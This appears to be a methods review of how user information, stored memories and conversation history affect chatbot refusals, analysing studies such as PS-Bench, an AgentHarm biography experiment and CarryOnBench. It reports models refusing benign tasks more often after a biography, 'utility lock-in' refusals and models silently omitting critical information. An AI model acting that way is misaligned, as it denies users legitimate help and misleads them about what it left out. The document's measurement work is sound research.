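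Carryover could also make the responses less alike. If refusing once made a model more likely to comply the next time, the answers would disagree more often and the correlation would fall. Liu and Zhang note that a weak or negative correlation, or unusually noisy second answers, can cancel the gain from measuring people twice.

An experimenter can check whether a model is repeating itself by measuring how often its two answers to the same request differ when the user information stays the same, first across two new sessions and then within one conversation (a repeat control). If the answers differ in 20% of cases across sessions but only 5% within a conversation, the extra agreement comes from the conversation.

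### What pairing can't remove

Even perfect matching doesn't remove the randomness in a model's responses. Yang and colleagues repeated a panel of 20 questions on five models and compared pairs of answers from the same model to the same question under the same condition. Only one of the two answers fully complied in 7.3% of pairs when the question was asked cold, 12.7% after forged refusals and 4.7% after forged acceptances. If the main comparison was equally noisy, this randomness accounts for about a third of the variance that remained after pairing. The rest would come from real differences between questions and models in how strongly the history affected the response.

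Repeating each trial reduces the randomness but not those real differences. For n requests with k responses each per condition, the variance of the estimated effect is

V = (ω² + 2w/k) / n

where ω is the standard deviation of the true effect across requests and w is the average variance of a single response to a given request. More repeats shrink only the second term, while more requests shrink both.

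In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Til Jordan states that precision "depends on the number of items rather than on replicates per item". On eight of the nine models, between 74% and 95% of the variation in the effect from one request to another was real, even though the estimates for each request came from only ten trials per condition. The standard deviation of the true effect was between 24.6 and 35.5 points on those models. For Claude Opus 5, Jordan gives the margin of error, half the width of the 95% interval, for different study sizes:

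| Requests | Responses per request and condition | Total responses per condition | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | ±19.4 points |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | ±12.9 points |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | about ±8.6 points |

Asking 60 requests once each gives a more precise result than asking ten requests ten times each, with 40% fewer responses. Asking each of the 60 requests ten times instead of once reduces the margin by only a third. The standard deviation for Opus 5 was 31.2 points, so more repeats could not bring the margin for 60 requests below about ±7.9 points.

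The formula also shows how to spend a fixed budget. If the experimenter can afford N responses per condition, so that nk = N, the variance is

V = ω²/n + 2w/N

The second term is the same however the experimenter divides the budget, and the first is smallest when each response is to a different request. So if new requests take no extra effort or money, repeating a request is never a better use of a session than adding a new one.

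Adding new requests is difficult, though, because requests that a model sometimes refuses are scarce and most attempts to write them fail. When Jordan had a model write candidates from a specification, only 10.0% were usable, meaning that Claude Opus 5 refused them at least once in four tries. Giving the model examples of declined and answered requests instead raised the share to 70.0%. Near-copies of existing requests wouldn't help much, because similar requests tend to give similar results. Jordan's 60 requests covered 35 kinds of institution, and resampling whole kinds instead of single requests left the intervals for one of the main comparisons unchanged, so similarity doesn't seem to have been a serious problem there.

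Repeats are more useful when the effect is about the same for every request. On Gemini 3 Flash, the effect's true standard deviation across requests was only 7.0 points. For a model like that, a second response to an old request adds nearly as much precision as a response to a new one. Repeats are also the right choice when only particular requests matter, for example when a locksmiths' association is studying the lock question.

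Repeated answers from some models add little new information. At default settings, 23.3% of the pairs of repeated final answers from GPT-5.6 Sol matched exactly, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5 mini and under 0.7% for every other model.

When a study has several responses per request, researchers can keep the advantage of pairing by averaging each request's responses within each condition, subtracting one average from the other, and calculating the error from the spread of the n differences. Jordan did this, then tested the result by reversing the signs of the differences in every possible combination and finding how often the average was at least as far from zero as the observed average. With one response per request in each condition, each difference is +1, −1 or 0, and this test is the exact McNemar test.

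### The evidence from surveys

Political scientists have debated the same trade-off with human respondents. Most survey experiments measure each person's opinion once, after the treatment, because researchers fear that an earlier question will influence the later answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared this design with repeated measures designs in six studies. They found that repeated measures tended to give the same results with substantially more precision, and they encourage researchers to adopt these designs.

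Diana Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, cite Clifford and colleagues' estimates of the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Clifford and colleagues estimated that a study would need around 1,000 respondents if it measured them once, and between 200 and 600 if it measured them twice, depending on how strongly the two answers correlate.

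Only one of the six studies, the welfare-spending survey of 453 respondents that Liu and Zhang reanalysed, gave everyone in the repeated-measures group both treatments. The estimated effect of the wording on a three-point scale was −0.289 (standard error 0.070) using only first answers and −0.278 (standard error 0.033) using both answers. The second estimate is as precise as one based on first answers from about 4.6 times as many people. Having two answers per person accounts for a factor of about two, and the correlation between those answers accounts for another factor of about two.

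An experimenter testing a model can get both factors without a shared conversation, by opening more sessions for the first and using the same requests for the second. The correlation needn't be lower, either. Liu and Zhang calculated a close equivalent of r for 30 outcomes in published studies of people and found a median of 0.27, compared with 0.40 for the isolated sessions in 3R-Bench.

A much larger study by Jordan and colleagues has since found that effects were consistently somewhat smaller with repeated measures. They ran six experiments with 13,163 American adults in three samples, randomly varying whether the survey measured opinions once or twice. Three of the experiments gave each respondent both treatments. Liu and Zhang cite a 2026 version of this work that puts the reduction at roughly 20%. Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated measures for most purposes, because the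 gain in precision usually outweighs such a small bias.

Which design has the smaller total error depends on the size of the study. The typical total error of an estimate is √(bias² + standard error²). Suppose a single conversation shrank the 15-point effect in the invented example by 20%, a bias of 3 points, and the standard errors with 100 requests stayed at 3.3 points for the conversation and 5.7 for separate sessions. The total errors would then be 4.4 and 5.7 points. With 1,000 requests, the standard errors would be much smaller but the bias would be the same, so the total errors would be 3.2 and 1.8 points. Separate sessions have the smaller total error from about 240 requests, or from about 22 with the example's actual bias of 10 points.

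There is little reason to expect the bias to be as small in a chatbot as it is in surveys, since even a harmless first question had large effects on some models in Til Jordan's study. A model also receives its earlier answer word for word, while people may be less aware of theirs. In one of Clifford and colleagues' experiments, many of the students who changed their answer between the two measurements reported that their opinion had not changed. Jordan and colleagues suggest that these students may not have noticed the repetition, or may not have been paying attention.

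Clifford and colleagues tested whether asking twice distorts an answer by running the same survey experiments in both designs and comparing the effects. The same method would work for chatbot refusals. Researchers would randomly assign a large set of requests to separate sessions or to single conversations, use the same introduction in both, and estimate the introduction's effect in each. If the two estimates agree to within a few points, single conversations are safe to use with that model and that kind of request.

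## What have comparisons between separate sessions found?

Two studies from 2026 gave models the same requests in separate sessions, with and without information about the user. In one, memories of earlier conversations led models to give more harmful answers, but in the other, a short biography made models refuse more often. Neither study repeated a request within a session, so both compare the p01 and p00 conditions, and repetition can't explain why their results differ.

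### Harmful answers from chatbots with memory

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced PS-Bench, a benchmark of 750 harmful requests in eight categories. They tested five models with each of five memory frameworks, which are programs that store facts from a user's conversations and retrieve some of them when the user writes again. The memories came from the conversation histories of ten fictional users and contained nothing harmful. For each request, the framework retrieved three memories and added them to the prompt. The baseline used the same prompt template without user information.

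An automatic judge counted an answer as harmful if it accepted the premise of the request and gave details that could help someone cause harm. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160 answers. A model can also respond with general or useless information that is neither harmful nor a refusal, so the share of harmful answers and the refusal rate do not necessarily add up to 100%.

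| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With memory, across five frameworks | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 10.0–14.8 | 69–102% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 3.7–6.5 | 16–28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 8.1–13.2 | 69–112% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 5.3–13.6 | 62–158% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 12.4–21.9 | 138–244% |

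The average share of harmful answers rose in all 25 combinations of model and framework. Guo and colleagues report relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%, but these figures depend heavily on the baselines. With the LDAgent framework, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 all gave harmful answers to between 28% and 31% of requests, but the relative increases were 21%, 97% and 244% respectively, mainly because the models started from very different rates.

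The baselines also come from much less data than the figures with memory. Seven of the categories contain 100 requests each, and their baselines are all whole percentages. The privacy category contains 50 requests, and its baselines are all even percentages. Both patterns are what one answer per request would produce. The figures with memory are averages over ten users, and their decimals are also consistent with one answer per request for each user. Each model's baseline therefore seems to come from 750 answers, and each figure with memory from 7,500.

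If the requests are treated as random draws from a larger population, the 95% interval around GPT-4o's baseline is about ±2.4 points, much smaller than the rise of at least 10 points. For GPT-4o-mini, the interval is about ±2.8 points, and the smallest rise is only 3.7 points. Comparing responses to the same request across conditions would give a more precise result, but Guo and colleagues report no paired analysis or significance test. One of their appendix tables also gives GPT-4o-mini's baseline as 19.0% instead of 23.1%. They don't explain this 4.1-point difference, which is larger than the smallest rise they report for the model.

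For each model, all five frameworks are compared with the same baseline, so an unusually low baseline would exaggerate all five increases. The consistency across models is better evidence, because each model has its own baseline. The results are convincing evidence of a general rise in harmful answers, but the small differences between frameworks on GPT-4o-mini are less reliable.

### Is the content of the memories responsible?

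Guo and colleagues call their explanation intent legitimation. They argue that harmless facts about a user can make a harmful request seem to have an innocent purpose. In their opening example, an agent that knew about a user's hiking plans treated a dangerous question about fire as a question about campfires.

To test this, they wrote extra conversations about five themes, such as depression and financial difficulty, and added them to some users' histories. They report that harmful answers rose mainly in the categories related to each theme. However, they measured the increases against a baseline without memory, so the increases include the effect of the users' ordinary memories. They also gave each theme to the two users whose characters suited it best, so differences between themes could partly be differences between users.

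With the LDAgent framework, the extra conversations barely changed GPT-4o's overall share of harmful answers, which went from 28.6% to 29.2%. With the A-Mem framework, the share rose from 24.5% to 28.5%, but most of that rise came from the privacy category. This category is hard to compare with the others because a model can't disclose a user's address unless it has the address. When the researchers added personal details to the histories, the share of harmful answers in this category rose from 7.4% to 26.8% with A-Mem.

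Harmful answers also became more common as the number of retrieved memories increased. GPT-4o-mini with LDAgent gave harmful answers to 25.1% of requests with one memory, 28.1% with three, 30.2% with five and 31.2% with ten. This fits the idea that more personal information gives the model more ways to justify a request, but adding memories also makes the prompt longer. A control with the same amount of text that isn't about the user would help separate these explanations.

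Guo and colleagues also tested a remedy: the agent looks for memories that might legitimize a request, then adds a safety reminder to the prompt. With GPT-4o-mini and the MemOS framework, this reduced harmful answers from 28.7% to 19.6%. They conclude that intent legitimation is the main cause of the problem. But 19.6% is below the 23.1% baseline without memory, so the reminder did more than cancel the effect of the memories. It also includes a general instruction to refuse harmful requests, which would probably reduce harmful answers even without memories, but the researchers did not test this.

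In another experiment, the researchers generated 1,986 new harmful requests that fitted the users' lives. On Qwen3-235B, the average rise across three frameworks was 14.1 points for these requests, compared with 10.6 for the original ones. On GPT-4o-mini, the rises were 5.3 and 5.7 points, respectively. Fitting a request to the user therefore seems to increase the effect of memory on Qwen3-235B but not on GPT-4o-mini.

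The effect also varied widely between users. With Qwen3-235B and MemOS, harmful answers to the tailored requests rose from 15.8% to 40.8% for one user and from 6.6% to 15.9% for another. Each user had different requests, which may explain part of this variation. Even so, testing several users is worthwhile, because a study with only one could have found a rise of either 9 or 25 points.

### More refusals after a short biography

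Yildirim's AgentHarm study used a much simpler personalizing context, a bland biography with or without a sentence disclosing a mental health condition. It tested eight models on 176 harmful tasks and their benign versions, with each biography and with none. The table gives refusal rates on the harmful tasks. An asterisk marks a statistically significant increase over the no-biography condition after correction for multiple tests.

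| Model | No biography | Plain biography | Biography with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7% | 56.8%* | 61.9%* |
| GPT 5.2 | 48.9% | 52.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT 5-mini | 44.3% | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2% | 38.1% | 43.2%* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.6% | 90.3% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

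Adding a biography also made some models refuse more benign tasks, which made them less useful for legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of these tasks with no biography, 38.1% with a plain biography and 46.0% with the disclosure. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 19.3%, 27.8% and 32.4%. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek 3.2 refused almost none of the benign tasks in any condition.

Yildirim compared refusals with an exact McNemar test. Testing eight models at the 5% level makes a false positive more likely, so Yildirim adjusted the results with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results below 5%. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by the p-value's rank, starting from the smallest. GPT 5.2's refusal rate rose 10.2 points from no biography to disclosure, with a p-value of 0.025.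 This was the third smallest of the eight, so the adjusted value was about 0.025 × 8/3, or 0.066 using the unrounded p-value, and the rise was not significant at the 5% level.

On benign tasks, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 refused significantly more often with a plain biography than with no biography, and also significantly more often with a biography that included a mental health disclosure than with no biography, after correction. However, adding the disclosure to an existing biography did not significantly change refusals for any model on the harmful tasks, on the benign tasks, or in a third set of runs where the prompt discouraged refusals. The study is therefore better evidence that a biography can increase refusals than that a mental health disclosure does.

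The disclosure may still affect refusals, despite the lack of a significant result. On harmful tasks, it raised the refusal rate of six models and lowered that of two, with an average rise of about 1.9 points. A study with one run per task could easily miss an effect this small. The plain biography raised refusals on harmful tasks for all eight models, by an average of 3.5 points. If it had no effect, all eight changes would point in the same direction less than 1% of the time. The evidence for a small general effect is therefore stronger than the individual tests suggest.

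Two of the results show why the number of discordant pairs matters. GPT 5.2 refused 18 more harmful tasks with the disclosure than with no biography, and Opus 4.5 refused 18 more benign tasks with the plain biography than with none. The p-values were 0.025 for GPT 5.2 and below 0.001 for Opus 4.5, which implies that GPT 5.2's outcome changed on nearly 60 tasks, with many changes cancelling each other out, while Opus 4.5's changed on at most 28. Running the condition without a biography twice would show how many of GPT 5.2's changes were due to randomness.

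In the comparison between no biography and a plain one, the biography adds information about the user, but it also makes the prompt longer and comes with a fixed phrase that connects it to the task. Either the added length or the phrase could affect refusals, even if the user's job and hobbies do not.

In tests of three models, Yildirim also replaced the mental health condition with a chronic health condition or a physical disability. None of the differences in refusals between these biographies was significant after correction. The study also scored how well the models completed each task. On benign tasks, the mental health disclosure lowered the scores of DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.6 and 5.0 points compared with the plain biography. These drops were not significant when the correction covered eight models, but they were when it covered only the three models in the additional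 test.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

The studies differ in almost every part of their design, so several explanations are possible.

| | PS-Bench | AgentHarm study |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the user | Three memories retrieved for each request | The same short biography for every task |
| Position | In a template that allows the model to use memories | At the start of the user's message |
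| Request | A single question or instruction | A task in several steps, with tools |
| Main outcome | A harmful answer | A refusal at any point, and a score for completing the task |
| Users | Ten | One, with or without a disclosure |

PS-Bench and Yildirim's study found opposite effects in what appears to be the same DeepSeek model, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. In PS-Bench, memory raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 9.0% to at least 21.4%. In Yildirim's study, its refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 47.7% with no biography to 61.9% with disclosure.

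The studies also measure different outcomes, but this doesn't remove the conflict. The AgentHarm score measures how much of a harmful task the model completes, which is closer to PS-Bench's measure than the refusal rate is. DeepSeek's score fell from 38.9% with no biography to 32.1% with the plain biography and 29.2% with the disclosure, whereas PS-Bench's measure of harmful output rose with information about the user.

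A refusal may come from a separate filter instead of the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* screened 7,664 prompts on Claude Opus 5. A filter stopped 794 of them, and the model itself refused 790. Information about the user might affect the filter and the model differently, and a total refusal rate wouldn't show this, so researchers should record filter blocks and the model's written refusals separately where they can.

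The kind of information seems a more promising explanation. A memory framework retrieves memories related to the request, so they are more likely to suggest an innocent reason for it. Yildirim's biography has the same details about work and leisure before every task, and it gives no reason for a harmful one. Such an introduction might even seem strange to the model when a harmful instruction follows.

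But PS-Bench also has evidence against a simple distinction between memories and biographies. Two of its frameworks can add a profile of the user's personality to the retrieved memories. On GPT-4o-mini, adding the profile raised the rate of harmful answers from 28.1% to 33.6% with LDAgent and from 28.7% to 35.4% with MemOS. So a description of the user can increase harmful answers, at least when it accompanies memories in that template.

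The template may be part of the reason. It includes an instruction to reply in a natural, spoken tone and permission to draw on the user's memories and personality where appropriate. The baseline includes the same instruction but no user information, so memory and permission to use it take effect together. Yildirim's prompt puts the biography before the task with no guidance on how to use it.

The type of task could also matter. A model that answers a question can be vague or misread the question's purpose. An agent with tools has to take a series of actions, which gives it more opportunities to decline, and Yildirim counts a refusal at any step.

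An experimenter could test these explanations by swapping parts of the two designs. Putting Yildirim's biography into the PS-Bench template would show whether the template reverses the biography's effect. Putting retrieved memories in front of the AgentHarm tasks would show whether relevant information makes an agent more compliant. Both tests should use the same model and judge. Until someone runs them, the two studies together support only the claim that information about the user can increase or decrease refusals.

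### Personas and the models' picture of the user

Research on personas also shows how much results depend on the model and the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 16 open-weight models refused harmless classification tasks. The prompts asked how a person from one of 15 groups, defined by gender, race, religion or disability, would label a text. The researchers randomly combined the groups with nine versions of the prompt to avoid testing every combination.

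Models refused 14.7% of the prompts about offensive language, 5.6% of those about politeness and 1.4% of those about logical relations between sentences. On the offensive language task, the rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 87.4%. Differences between personas were smaller but still substantial. Averaged across models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% when the persona was a Black person and 4.2% when it was an able-bodied person. In a statistical comparison, the model was the most important factor, followed by the task, the persona and the wording.

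However, these personas don't describe the user. Asking a model how a Black person would judge a text is different from telling it that the user is Black, and the model may be refusing to guess the opinions of a whole group. Comparing these responses with responses to prompts that mention no persona has the same problem, because removing the persona changes the question. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also identified refusals from the opening words of the response, without checking the labels by hand.

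An older study, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024), asked models to adopt personas themselves. It treated a group of personas as unequal only if its refusal rates varied more than those of control personas. A similar comparison would be useful for user biographies. If refusals vary as much between several bland biographies as between a bland one and one that includes a disclosure, the content of the disclosure may not be the cause of the difference.

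Researchers have also looked for representations of the user inside models. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) divides information about a user into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and finds that each kind corresponds to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity. A prompt's position along these directions predicts whether the model will refuse it, and changing the activity along them changes the user profile that the model infers. The prediction alone does not prove that the inferred profile causes the refusal, because a suspicious request could suggest a malicious user and also lead to a refusal for other reasons.

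Guo and colleagues report that adding memories moved Qwen3-8B's internal activity for harmful requests towards its activity for harmless ones. This is consistent with their explanation, but adding any harmless text might have a similar effect.

### Do the results apply to newer models?

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, and refusals can change sharply between versions. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave three versions of Claude Opus the same 141 prompts about biological research, five times each. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, and each refused in only three trials where the other did not. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had usually answered, and no prompts changed in the opposite direction. It refused benign prompts 76.6% of the time, compared with 32.9% for Opus 4.5.

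Yildirim's figures for Opus 4.5 might therefore have been a reasonable guide to Opus 4.6, but probably not to Opus 4.7. The effect of a biography could change even if its cause stayed the same, because a model that already refuses nearly everything has little room to refuse more, as Opus 4.5's results on harmful tasks show.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) is a newer study that compared models with and without memory, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. It measured how often they left out critical information, not how often they refused. A memory that the user was anxious and preferred short, simple answers raised the omission rate from 4% to about 13% for GPT-6 Luna and 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The models usually didn't tell the user about the omissions. Stored information can therefore still change newer models' answers in ways that a study counting only refusals could miss. But these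 results don't show whether memory would raise or lower refusals on the PS-Bench or AgentHarm requests.

### When the sessions differ in more than the user

Separate sessions prevent carryover within a conversation, but the two prompts can still differ in ways unrelated to the user. Even a small change in layout can have a large effect on refusals. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between a gamble and a certain outcome. On one task, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of the study's requests.

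An introduction can change the layout in a similar way. If the locksmith's question opens the message in one condition and follows a paragraph in the other, the question's position could cause a change in refusals. The experimenter can control for this by putting a neutral paragraph of the same length before the question in the first condition, as in the repeat control. Testing several versions of both paragraphs would also make the result depend less on the exact wording.

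For a chatbot with memory, the researcher should also keep the number of memories and their total length the same. One condition could use the locksmith's memories and another could use memories about an unrelated subject. A third condition with no memories would help, because comparing it with the unrelated memories would show the effect of the extra text.

### When stored memory connects the sessions

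Products with long-term memory can undermine the between-condition design in a more basic way, by carrying information about the user from one session to another. Suppose the locksmith introduces herself in one session and the product saves her profession. When the experimenter opens a new session and asks the lock question without an introduction, the product may still add her profession to the prompt. That session would then no longer serve as the condition without user information.

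If this happens in a share f of the sessions without an introduction, and the stored note has the same effect as the introduction, the measured difference is

p01 − [(1 − f)p00 + f·p01] = (1 − f)(p01 − p00)

In the earlier example, the introduction lowers the refusal rate from 50% to 40%. If half of the sessions without an introduction were contaminated, the study would measure a fall of only 5 points. Running more sessions on the same account wouldn't correct this, and could make it worse if the product retrieved the note more often as the study went on.

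The product may also store the requests and answers themselves. Guo and colleagues argue that this could gradually weaken a chatbot's limits, as it saves a harmful answer, retrieves it later and becomes more willing to give another. They tested each harmful request in isolation, so they did not measure this feedback loop. It seems equally possible that a stored refusal would make later refusals more likely.

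With either loop, sessions on the same account would no longer be independent, so the usual standard errors would be too small. The order of the sessions would also matter again, even though no conversation contained more than one request.

Contamination could be especially strong in a memory framework that retrieves only three entries. If the framework saved every test request, a question about locks would probably bring back earlier questions about locks, since they would be among the closest matches. Those questions could displace the memories that the experimenter wanted to test.

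Saving a copy of the whole memory store before the study and restoring it before every request is safer than deleting the new entries after each request, which might not undo every change. A-Mem, for example, revises its descriptions of older memories when new ones arrive. If the framework allows it, the experimenter can also turn off writing to memory during the test.

In a consumer app, the equivalent is to turn memory off for the sessions without personalizing context, or to use a new account for each session. Turning memory off in only one condition could change the app's hidden instructions as well as the information about the user. Where the product allows it, it is better to keep memory on in both conditions and use accounts that differ only in their stored memories.

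An experimenter can check for contamination by sending the same cold requests to the accounts that are supposed to know nothing about the user, at the beginning and end of the study. If the refusal rate changes by more than chance would explain, either something has carried over or the company has changed the model. Sending the requests to new accounts at the end would help tell the two apart, because a model change would affect the new accounts too.

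## When is a single conversation the right thing to test?

A locksmith might not think to mention her trade until the model has refused her request. To study what happens when she then mentions it, an experimenter needs a conversation that already contains a refusal, which standalone requests don't provide.

This is probably a common position. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) cites research on how people talking to each other try to repair a misunderstanding before giving up on what they wanted. The paper doesn't measure how often chatbot users do this, but explaining oneself is an obvious response to a refusal.

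A study of personalization and refusal could be trying to answer any of three questions, and each needs a different comparison.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| What does a user get if the model already knows who she is? | p01 with p00, in separate sessions |
| What does a refused user gain by explaining who she is? | p11 with p10, after a first refusal |
| How do answers drift as the model learns more about someone? | The same request at several points in a long conversation |

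The four refusal rates also show how much the timing of an explanation matters. The difference p11 − p01 compares a locksmith who explains herself between two asks with one who explains herself before her only ask. In the invented example from the repeat control, these rates were 55% and 40%, so explaining late raised the refusal rate by 15 percentage points. Repetition accounted for 12 of those points and the interaction for the other 3.

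### Explaining at the start or later

Zheng and colleagues came closest to comparing early and late explanations directly. Their benchmark, CarryOnBench, contains 398 requests that look harmful, each paired with a harmless purpose taken from a dataset in which human annotators had judged the context safe. They tested 14 models under four conditions:

- The user made the request without explaining it, and the researchers scored the first reply.
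- The user stated the purpose in the same message as the request.
- The user made the request alone, then revealed the purpose in at least one later message.
- The user made the request alone, then only pushed back, reworded it or said things like "I see".

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the later user messages. It followed a fixed sequence of moves, such as giving a justification or asking again, and adapted the wording to the conversation so far. The conversations averaged four model replies.

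The study measured how much information the replies supplied instead of measuring refusals. For each request, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose, and an automatic judge checked which of them each reply supplied. A conversation's score is the percentage of items that appeared in at least one reply, so repeating an item doesn't raise the score.

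| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the start | Purpose revealed later | Purpose never revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 52.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.2 | 35.7 | 37.0 | 17.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.0 | 40.0 | 45.1 | 27.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 23.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 34.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23.5 | 56.8 | 64.4 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.3 | 56.8 | 71.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0 | 61.2 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
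| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 49.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.7 | 48.8 | 51.3 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 52.1 | 57.4 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.6 | 72.1 | 74.8 | 48.6 |

The first reply to the bare request met between 10.5% and 37.6% of the user's need. When the same message included the purpose, a single reply met between 25.2% and 72.1% (the paper's abstract gives the lower figure as 25.1%). The models therefore withheld information they could have given when the request left out the purpose.

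On 13 of the 14 models, users who explained themselves later ended up with more information than users who explained themselves at the start. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the exception, by 1.3 points. The advantage was usually small, with a median of about 5 points, but it reached 27 points on GPT-OSS-120B.

Zheng and colleagues also describe a failure called utility lock-in, in which a model refuses and never updates. Their example, DeepSeek-V3.1, does not fit the description well, because its score rose by 36.6 points when users explained their purpose. That is about average for the 14 models, and even the smallest rise among them was 23.8 points. The label fits individual conversations better. When the first reply supplied nothing from the checklist, the conversation's score still reached 48.4% on average if the user revealed her purpose, but stayed low if she didn't.

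### Several replies against one

The result for the 13 models compares everything one user learned over several replies with what another user learned from a single reply. More replies give a model more chances to cover the checklist, whether or not it has become more willing to help. For users who never revealed their purpose, the average score across the models also rose, from 24% after the first reply to 35% by the end.

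When users began explaining themselves only later in the conversation, each reply after that met only about 31% to 33% of the need on its own, while the single reply to a user who had explained herself at the start met 53% on average. The total for late explainers passed 53% only because different replies covered different items, and it reached 66.4% by the sixth reply. But comparing single replies is also unfair, because a later reply may address only a follow-up question and leave out what the model has already said.

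The published scores don't establish that explaining late works better than explaining early. To test that, the study would need a fifth condition, in which the user states her purpose at the start and then continues the conversation for just as long. As a rough estimate, if continuing added as many points to her score as it did for users of the same model who never explained themselves, she would outscore the late explainer on 12 of the 14 models. The real gain could be smaller, since fewer items would remain to be covered, or larger, since the model would know her purpose throughout.

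The same problem arises with refusals. In the invented example, the model refuses a stranger's first request 50% of the time. Suppose a locksmith who is refused then introduces herself and asks again, and the model refuses her again 70% of the time. With this approach, she never gets an answer in 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of conversations, compared with 40% if she introduces herself at the start and asks once. Waiting to introduce herself works better overall because she gets two attempts, even though the introduction comes at a worse time.

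Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, scored only the last reply and got the opposite result from Zheng and colleagues. They gave five models 627 tasks, including programming, mathematics and summarizing, and presented each task either in one message or in pieces over several turns. Splitting the tasks lowered every model's average score by 13.7 to 22.4 points out of 100. These tasks were not about refusal, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Still, the choice between scoring the last reply and adding up the scores of all replies could easily determine the direction of a comparison's result.

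Cumulative scoring also affects the safety results. Zheng and colleagues had a judge rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5 and gave each conversation the rating of its worst reply, which can only stay the same or rise as the conversation gets longer. By this measure, conversations in which users explained themselves ended at similar levels, between 3.0 and 3.3, however cautious the first reply had been. They conclude that an initial refusal gives no lasting safety advantage. Comparing only the last replies would give better evidence for that.

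The conversations in which users never explained themselves are the study's nearest equivalent to a repeat control. They ended about 25 points lower on average than conversations in which users revealed their purpose. However, the users who gave no explanation were not neutral. Some argued with the model, and replies to those messages scored 7.1 points below the model's average, while replies to brief acknowledgements such as "I see" scored 16.1 points below it. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that models become more cautious when users disengage, but a message that asks for nothing calls for little information in reply.

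### Branching

An experimenter can isolate the effect of a late explanation by copying one conversation and continuing it in two ways, which is called branching. For the lock question, the steps are:

1. Open a new session, ask the question and save the model's answer.
2. Make two copies of the history, which now consists of the question and that answer.
3. Add the locksmith's introduction to one copy and a neutral remark of the same length and form to the other, and let the model reply to each.
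4. Repeat the question word for word in both copies and record whether each answer is a refusal.
5. Start again from step 1 with a new session, until there are many first answers to each of many requests.

This is easy through an API, because the experimenter already sends the whole history with every message. Both copies contain the same request and first answer, word for word. They differ only in the user's next message, which is either the introduction or the remark, and in what follows from it, including the model's reply.

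If there are m first answers, the estimated effect is

(1/m) Σ (Iᵢ − Nᵢ)

where Iᵢ is 1 if the model refuses the repeated request after the introduction in the i-th pair of branches, and 0 if it doesn't, and Nᵢ is the same for the neutral remark. This estimates p11 − p10, the quantity that the repeat control also supplies. The advantage of branching is that differences between first answers cancel within each pair, so they no longer add noise to the comparison. It also saves one model reply per pair, since both branches share the first answer.

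To measure the effect on users who have just been refused, the experimenter can keep only the pairs that began with a refusal, as in the repeat control.

One first answer isn't enough to estimate the average effect, even if the experimenter continues it hundreds of times. Suppose half of the model's refusals invite the user to say more about her situation and half don't. The introduction lowers the refusal rate at the second ask by 20 points after a refusal that invites more detail, but by only 4 points after one that doesn't. The average effect is 12 points, but an experimenter who branched from a single refusal would get 20 or 4, and adding continuations would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

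In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a model play users with conditions such as depression or psychosis in conversations with nine chatbots, and an automatic judge rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10. The researchers then branched 482 conversations by going back to the first reply that scored at least 7 and replacing the user message before it with a calmer version. The new replies were much less concerning than the originals.

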